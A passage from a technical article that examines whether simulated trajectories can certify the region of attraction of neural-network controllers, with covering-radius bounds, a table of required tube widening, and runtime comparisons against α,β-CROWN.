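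They tested the second algorithm on systems of Kuramoto oscillators, which tend to synchronize, with two to six state variables. To measure how much of the true region of attraction the algorithm had proven, they estimated that region with an ordinary trajectory check. They simulated trajectories from 20,000 random starts for 50 units of time and counted a trajectory as converging if it ended within 0.05 of the target. For three oscillators, the limit on L was 13.3 and τ was 1.25, so a tube could widen by a factor of 17 million over the full period. A cell of useful size would have to pass the test much earlier.

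The method needs the position of the target, a value for τ and an upper bound on L over every state the trajectories can reach. The paper's abstract describes certifying stability "from trajectory data alone", but in both sets of experiments the bound on L came from the equations. Siegelmann and colleagues mention that researchers can also estimate L from data, but the result would be only as reliable as the estimate. Their conditions also assume exact trajectories, with no term for integration error. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested a neural controller.

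### Upgrading the published checks

The published checks of a million trajectories could become proofs only if the balls around the starting states covered the whole sublevel set. If that set is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, a million equal balls can cover it only if each has a radius r of at least 10^(−6/n). The recurrence test also limits how much the tube around a trajectory can widen before the trajectory returns. If the tube widens by a factor of e^(Lt), a start at distance 1 from the target can pass only if r·(1 + e^(Lt)) is at most 1, even when the simulated trajectory lands exactly on the target.

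| State variables | Smallest radius each trajectory must cover | Greatest permitted widening of the tube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 999 times |
| 4 | 0.032 | 31 times |
| 6 | 0.1 | 9 times |
| 12 | 0.32 | 2.2 times |

These figures are optimistic, because balls can't fill a region without overlapping, random starts leave gaps, and starts closer to the target cover less.

Turning a trajectory check into a proof looks unrealistic for the twelve-dimensional drone of Li and colleagues. The stiff spring above would exceed a widening of 2.2 times after 0.3 units of time, and a drone takes a while to return because it has to tilt before it can move sideways. The almost Lyapunov theorem doesn't help, since a trajectory check for convergence does not measure the volume where V rises. A separate test on a million random states could at best bound the share where V rises at 3 in a million, whose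 twelfth root is 0.35.

Niloy and colleagues' pendulum has only two state variables, so a million trajectories could be more than dense enough. Their drone has six, which makes it a harder case. For both systems, an ordinary tube around a trajectory covers only nearby starting states, and only for the simulated pattern of change in the outside quantity. A proof of their claim would need wider tubes that allow for every permitted pattern.

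Li and colleagues' systems with two state variables could probably pass a covering test, but α,β-CROWN already proves the decrease condition for them in about four seconds. Trajectory proofs might be most useful for their systems with four or six variables. At the earlier estimate of 34 seconds per million trajectories, simulating the numbers of trajectories given by the table's two bounds would take 50 seconds and 23 hours for four variables, compared with 21 hours for the formal proof of the cart. For six variables, it would take 1.7 hours and nine years.

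Such a proof would need a bound on L for the whole closed loop, including the neural controller. α,β-CROWN can already bound expressions that contain derivatives, so a similar computation might provide this bound. The researcher would also have to choose the starting states cell by cell instead of at random. A successful proof would show that the controller brings the system close to the target from every state in the region, even if the trained V were not a valid Lyapunov function.
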